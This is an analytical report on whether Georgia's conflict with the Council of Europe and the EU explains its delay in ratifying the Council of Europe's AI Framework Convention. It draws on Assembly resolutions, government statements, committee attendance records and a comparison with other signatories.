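Georgian politicians have continued to discuss AI in other international settings. In summer 2026, Georgia hosted the Parliamentary Assembly of the Black Sea Economic Cooperation (PABSEC), which adopted AI recommendations for national parliaments. The Parliament of Georgia's *Recommendations on AI Adopted at the 67th PABSEC General Assembly* (2026) emphasises trade, logistics and economic growth, and does not mention the Framework Convention.

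## Has the conflict with European institutions held up ratification?

The evidence does not show that the conflict has held up ratification. Nearly every other signatory has also yet to ratify, including states on good terms with both the Council of Europe and the European Union, and Georgian officials kept working in the Council's AI committees as the conflict got worse. The conflict may still have made the treaty a lower priority for Georgia's government, which has been in conflict with both organisations for most of the time since it signed the Framework Convention.

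### From the election to the walkout

The dispute with the EU was under way before Georgia signed the AI treaty. According to Olena Abramovych's *Грузія віддаляється від ЄС, а процес її вступу фактично зупинився* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report for Radio Svoboda, Georgia became a candidate for EU membership in December 2023, but the EU in effect suspended its accession in June 2024 over the "foreign influence" law. Bregadze signed the treaty about three months later.

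The election of 26 October 2024 worsened the conflict. Domestic observers, some international observers and all the opposition parties rejected the results, according to commonspace.eu's *Council of Europe Congress adopts critical resolution on Georgia*. Georgia's president called the election illegitimate and "a Russian special operation". Four days after the vote, the EU's ambassador in Tbilisi, Paweł Herczyński, said that Georgia's EU accession would remain suspended until the country returned to EU values, according to JAMnews' *EU leaders halt Georgia's accession process over government policies*.

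In November 2024 the Georgian authorities decided not to pursue EU accession talks until 2028, according to the Georgian news site Batumelebi (2025). Daily protests in Tbilisi began the same month.

The Council of Europe's dispute with Georgia escalated in January 2025, when members of its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) challenged the Georgian delegation's credentials, the formal approval a national delegation needs to sit there. The challenge was on "substantive grounds", meaning the state of democracy in Georgia. After the Assembly adopted a critical resolution, Georgian Dream withdrew from its work. Georgia therefore had no representatives there in April, when the Assembly called for the release of political prisoners and steps towards new elections, according to JAMnews' *PACE adopts new critical resolution on Georgia*. The Assembly also said that taking part with approved credentials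 was an obligation.

A third resolution, passed in October 2025 by 68 votes to 7 with 2 abstentions, condemned the Georgian authorities' growing hostility towards European institutions, according to DFWatch's *Council of Europe warns Georgia in new stern resolution*.

### The Assembly's report of June 2026

*The functioning of democratic institutions in Georgia* (2026) is the fullest account of the conflict. It was written by Edite Estrela and Sabina Ćudić, the Assembly's rapporteurs on Georgia, who monitor whether the country meets its obligations. They visited Tbilisi from 10 to 13 November 2025 and met the speaker of parliament, members of the ruling party and the opposition, civil society groups and three imprisoned opposition leaders, but government representatives refused to meet them.

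In their report of 3 June 2026, the rapporteurs found that Georgia had acted on none of the Assembly's urgent recommendations. The ruling party had asked the Constitutional Court to ban its main rivals, and prosecutors had charged leading opposition politicians with crimes against the state that carry 7 to 15 years in prison. Parliament had made breaches of its law on foreign grants punishable by up to 6 years in prison. Nobody had effectively investigated reports that police had beaten and tortured protesters. The rapporteurs concluded that genuinely democratic elections were not currently possible in Georgia, and that the situation raised "serious doubts" about the country's willingness to honour its obligations as a Council member.

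They also treated the abolition of the Personal Data Protection Service as a sign that Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze was gathering power. Part of this argument is questionable. They describe the audit office that took over the service's work as directly responsible to the prime minister, but the constitution guarantees the office's independence.

In the most important passage for the AI treaty, the rapporteurs asked Georgia's parliamentary speaker, the chairman of the legal affairs committee and Georgian Dream's members whether they would work with the Council on contested laws, including the "foreign influence" legislation and the Code of Administrative Offences. All of them said no, because Georgia was a sovereign nation and would change its laws only if the European Court of Human Rights ordered it to, and not even then if it considered the judgment political. Estrela and Ćudić complained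 that this reduced cooperation to litigation.

Even that route looks unreliable. Georgia has yet to fully carry out dozens of the Court's judgments. In April 2026 it deported the Azerbaijani journalist Afgan Sadigov despite the Court's interim measure prohibiting his removal to Azerbaijan.

The Assembly added the Sadigov case to the rapporteurs' draft and adopted it on 24 June 2026 as Resolution 2664, *The functioning of democratic institutions in Georgia*. It kept the draft's warning that banning the opposition would create a "one-party dictatorship" and be incompatible with Council of Europe membership. It also regretted that nobody had yet used Article 52 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets the Council's Secretary General ask a state to explain how its law gives effect to that convention, or Article 33, which lets one state take another to the Court.

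Reports of the vote differ slightly. Georgia Today's *PACE adopts resolution on Georgia, warns of continued democratic backsliding* (2026) gives 83 in favour, 5 against and 4 abstentions, while JAMnews' *PACE and European Parliament resolutions have crossed a ‘red line’* (2026) gives 84, 1 and 4. The majority was overwhelming in both counts, but only about 90 of the assembly's roughly 300 members voted.

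### The government's reply

The government set out its case the next day in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on the Resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly* (2026).

The ministry wrote that the rapporteurs' report "is not based on an objective, fact-driven assessment" and that the Council was increasingly becoming "an instrument for political pressure". It objected especially to calls to repeal laws "without proper legal justification", which it regarded as political interference in a sovereign state. But it also called Georgia "a responsible member of the Council of Europe" and said it was ready for cooperation "based on respect and trust".

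Georgian Dream's politicians were blunter. Kobakhidze said on 25 June that the resolution had "no value" for Georgia, according to Imedi's *Georgian PM slams PACE resolution, calls it inaccurate, politically motivated* (2026). JAMnews reported that the speaker, Shalva Papuashvili, told journalists that this resolution and a recent one from the European Parliament were a "blatant attack" on Georgia's sovereignty. In GPB First Channel's *MP Sharmanashvili* (2026), the ruling-party member Tengiz Sharmanashvili accused the Council of basing resolutions on falsehoods, "which is why we are no longer cooperating with them".

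The complaint about legal justification is the weakest part of the government's case. The Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law, had given detailed legal reasons in October 2025 for repealing several of the laws, though it found that a ban on in-kind support for political parties was within a state's discretion. Estrela and Ćudić report that the Georgian authorities had declined to meet the commission while it prepared the opinion. In January 2026, Georgia's own Public Defender also went to the Constitutional Court to challenge the new restrictions on protest.

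The conflict has continued since the June vote. On 8 July the parliamentary assembly of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) passed a resolution calling on Georgia to release political prisoners. Georgian Dream's delegates walked out of the session before the resolution passed, according to JAMnews' *OSCE Parliamentary Assembly adopts key resolution on Georgia* (2026). On 23 October rapporteurs from the Council's Congress of Local and Regional Authorities warned of a grave threat to local democracy. At that time the Constitutional Court was still considering the ruling party's request to ban opposition parties. The party had filed a new version of that request on 20 April. If the court's nine-month deadline runs from then, a decision is due by about 20 January 2027.

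The EU's position on Georgia's accession has barely changed. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Georgia 2025 Report* (2025) called Georgia a candidate "in name only", and the Georgian foreign ministry called the Commission's criticism "groundless" in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2025). The enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, used almost the same words as the report in October 2026, according to DFWatch's *Georgia is candidate country ‘only on paper’* (2026). When the Commission adopted its next annual assessment on 4 November 2026, it again said that accession had in effect stopped, Abramovych reported. These judgements concern EU membership, which is separate from the AI treaty.

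### The committee work that continued

Georgian officials continued to attend meetings of the committee that had drafted the treaty (CAI). The Council of Europe's list for the plenary of 17–19 September 2024, two weeks after the signing, includes Gugunava. Its list for the meeting of 26–28 November 2024 includes both him and Popiashvili, from the Personal Data Protection Service, which had not sent anyone to a plenary since February 2023. Georgia's delegation therefore grew in the same month that its government put off EU accession talks.

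Both men also appear on the Council of Europe's participant list for 3–5 November 2025. The secretariat marked remote participants as "Online", but not these two, so they probably travelled to Strasbourg. The following week, Georgian government representatives refused to meet the Assembly's rapporteurs in Tbilisi.

Georgia therefore took part in at least three of the four CAI plenaries between the signing and the end of 2025. As during the drafting, attendance does not reliably predict what a government will do next. Armenia sent nobody to those three meetings but signed the treaty in January 2026.

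The CDNET, the steering committee that took over from the CAI, first met on 15–17 April 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft meeting report* (2026), it made Gugunava its representative to the Council's education committee and, alongside an Azerbaijani delegate, to a committee drafting a text on online and digital addictions. He was the only member to receive two such posts. On the day the meeting opened, the Council's human rights commissioner was in Georgia, where he urged the authorities to repeal their "foreign influence" laws.

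These posts involve coordination between committees and give Gugunava no role in Georgia's ratification. But he works for the Justice Ministry, whose minister signed the treaty, so the government has an official who knows the text well and could help prepare a bill. Sending him to meetings requires little of the government and does not commit it to ratifying. His continued presence suggests that Georgia has not abandoned the treaty, but it is weaker evidence that Georgia intends to ratify.

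The CDNET scheduled its second plenary for 21–23 October 2026, a week after Georgia signed the Council's money-laundering protocol.

### Does the conflict explain the delay?

Neither the Assembly nor the EU has any say in whether Georgia ratifies, so the conflict could delay ratification only by making the government less willing to ratify or its officials less able to prepare.

Georgia's leaders may be unwilling to ratify. They reject the Council's advice on their laws, so they are unlikely to welcome a treaty that would require them to report to other states on their use of AI. They may also have a more specific reason to avoid ratification, because it would invite questions about the facial recognition software that police appear to use to identify protesters. In October 2025 parliament sharply increased the penalties for covering one's face at a protest, and cameras can identify people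 more easily when their faces are uncovered. Parliament also sharply increased the penalties for blocking a road that month, and in December it extended the protest rules fully to pedestrian areas.

The leaders' refusal is only weak evidence about new treaties, however, because the rapporteurs had asked them about existing laws that the Council wanted changed. A government that changes its laws only when a court orders it to could still ratify the Framework Convention, which has no court, and then ignore any recommendations. Hostility to European supervision might therefore lead to ratification without compliance as easily as to no ratification.

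The timing of the signature is also inconclusive. Georgia signed when its EU accession was already on hold, so conflict with European institutions did not stop it from taking the first step. But signing commits a government to little, and one that wanted credit for a human rights treaty without its duties would sign and not ratify, as Georgia has done so far.

The CDNET's April 2026 report seems to offer more direct evidence. When delegates discussed progress towards ratification, the representatives of Moldova, Canada and Israel described continuing efforts to speed it up, but the report records no such statement from Georgia. The table compares these four signatories with two others.

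| Signatory | Signed | Efforts reported to the CDNET, April 2026 | Ratified by 26 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | September 2024 | None recorded | No |
| Moldova | September 2024 | Yes | No |
| Israel | September 2024 | Yes | No |
| Canada | February 2025 | Yes | No |
| Norway | September 2024 | None recorded | No |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | December 2025 | None recorded | Yes, 28 October 2026 |

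Georgia's silence was ordinary. The report records no ratification work for 15 of the treaty's 19 signatories at the time, including Georgia. The other four were the EU, which was about to ratify, and three states that reported efforts. Bosnia and Herzegovina, one of the 15, six months later became the first state to ratify. The three states that reported efforts had not ratified by late November, so what a delegate told the committee in April was a poor predictor of ratification.

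Moldova is the most useful comparison. It signed on the same day as Georgia, is also a small EU candidate from the former Soviet Union, and has no comparable conflict with the Council of Europe, whose ministers it hosted in May 2026. Moldova still hasn't ratified the convention, though its government says it is trying to. Georgia might well not have ratified either, even if it had been on equally good terms with the Council.

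This comparison doesn't rule out that the conflict played some part. Two states can be late for different reasons, and Moldova at least reported that it was working on the problem. But 19 of the 20 states that signed the treaty have not ratified it, so Georgia's delay needs no special explanation.

The conflict may have done more damage to Georgia's ability to prepare. The Personal Data Protection Service, which had sent Popiashvili to the CAI, no longer exists. In March 2026 parliament also widened its definition of a grant to include technical assistance and salaries that international organisations pay to Georgian experts. Parliament introduced some exemptions for international organisations in April, but NGOs still face inspections and heavy penalties. Several have closed, according to Estrela and Ćudić, so fewer people outside government are free to study the treaty or press ministers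 to ratify it.

Georgian Dream has the votes in parliament, which used accelerated procedures for its protest penalties in October 2025, its university reform in February 2026 and its grant exemptions in April. Parliament could have passed a short ratification bill as quickly if the government had wanted it to, so a lack of parliamentary time does not convincingly explain the delay.

It is unclear why the government has not wanted the treaty ratified. Neither the foreign ministry's June 2026 statement nor the resolution it answers mentions the AI treaty, so the two sides were not openly arguing about ratification. The simplest explanation is that ratification is a low priority, which would also explain why many other signatories have not ratified. The conflict would become a much better explanation if Moldova and several others ratified over the next year and Georgia still did not, despite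 having a secure majority and an experienced official already in place.
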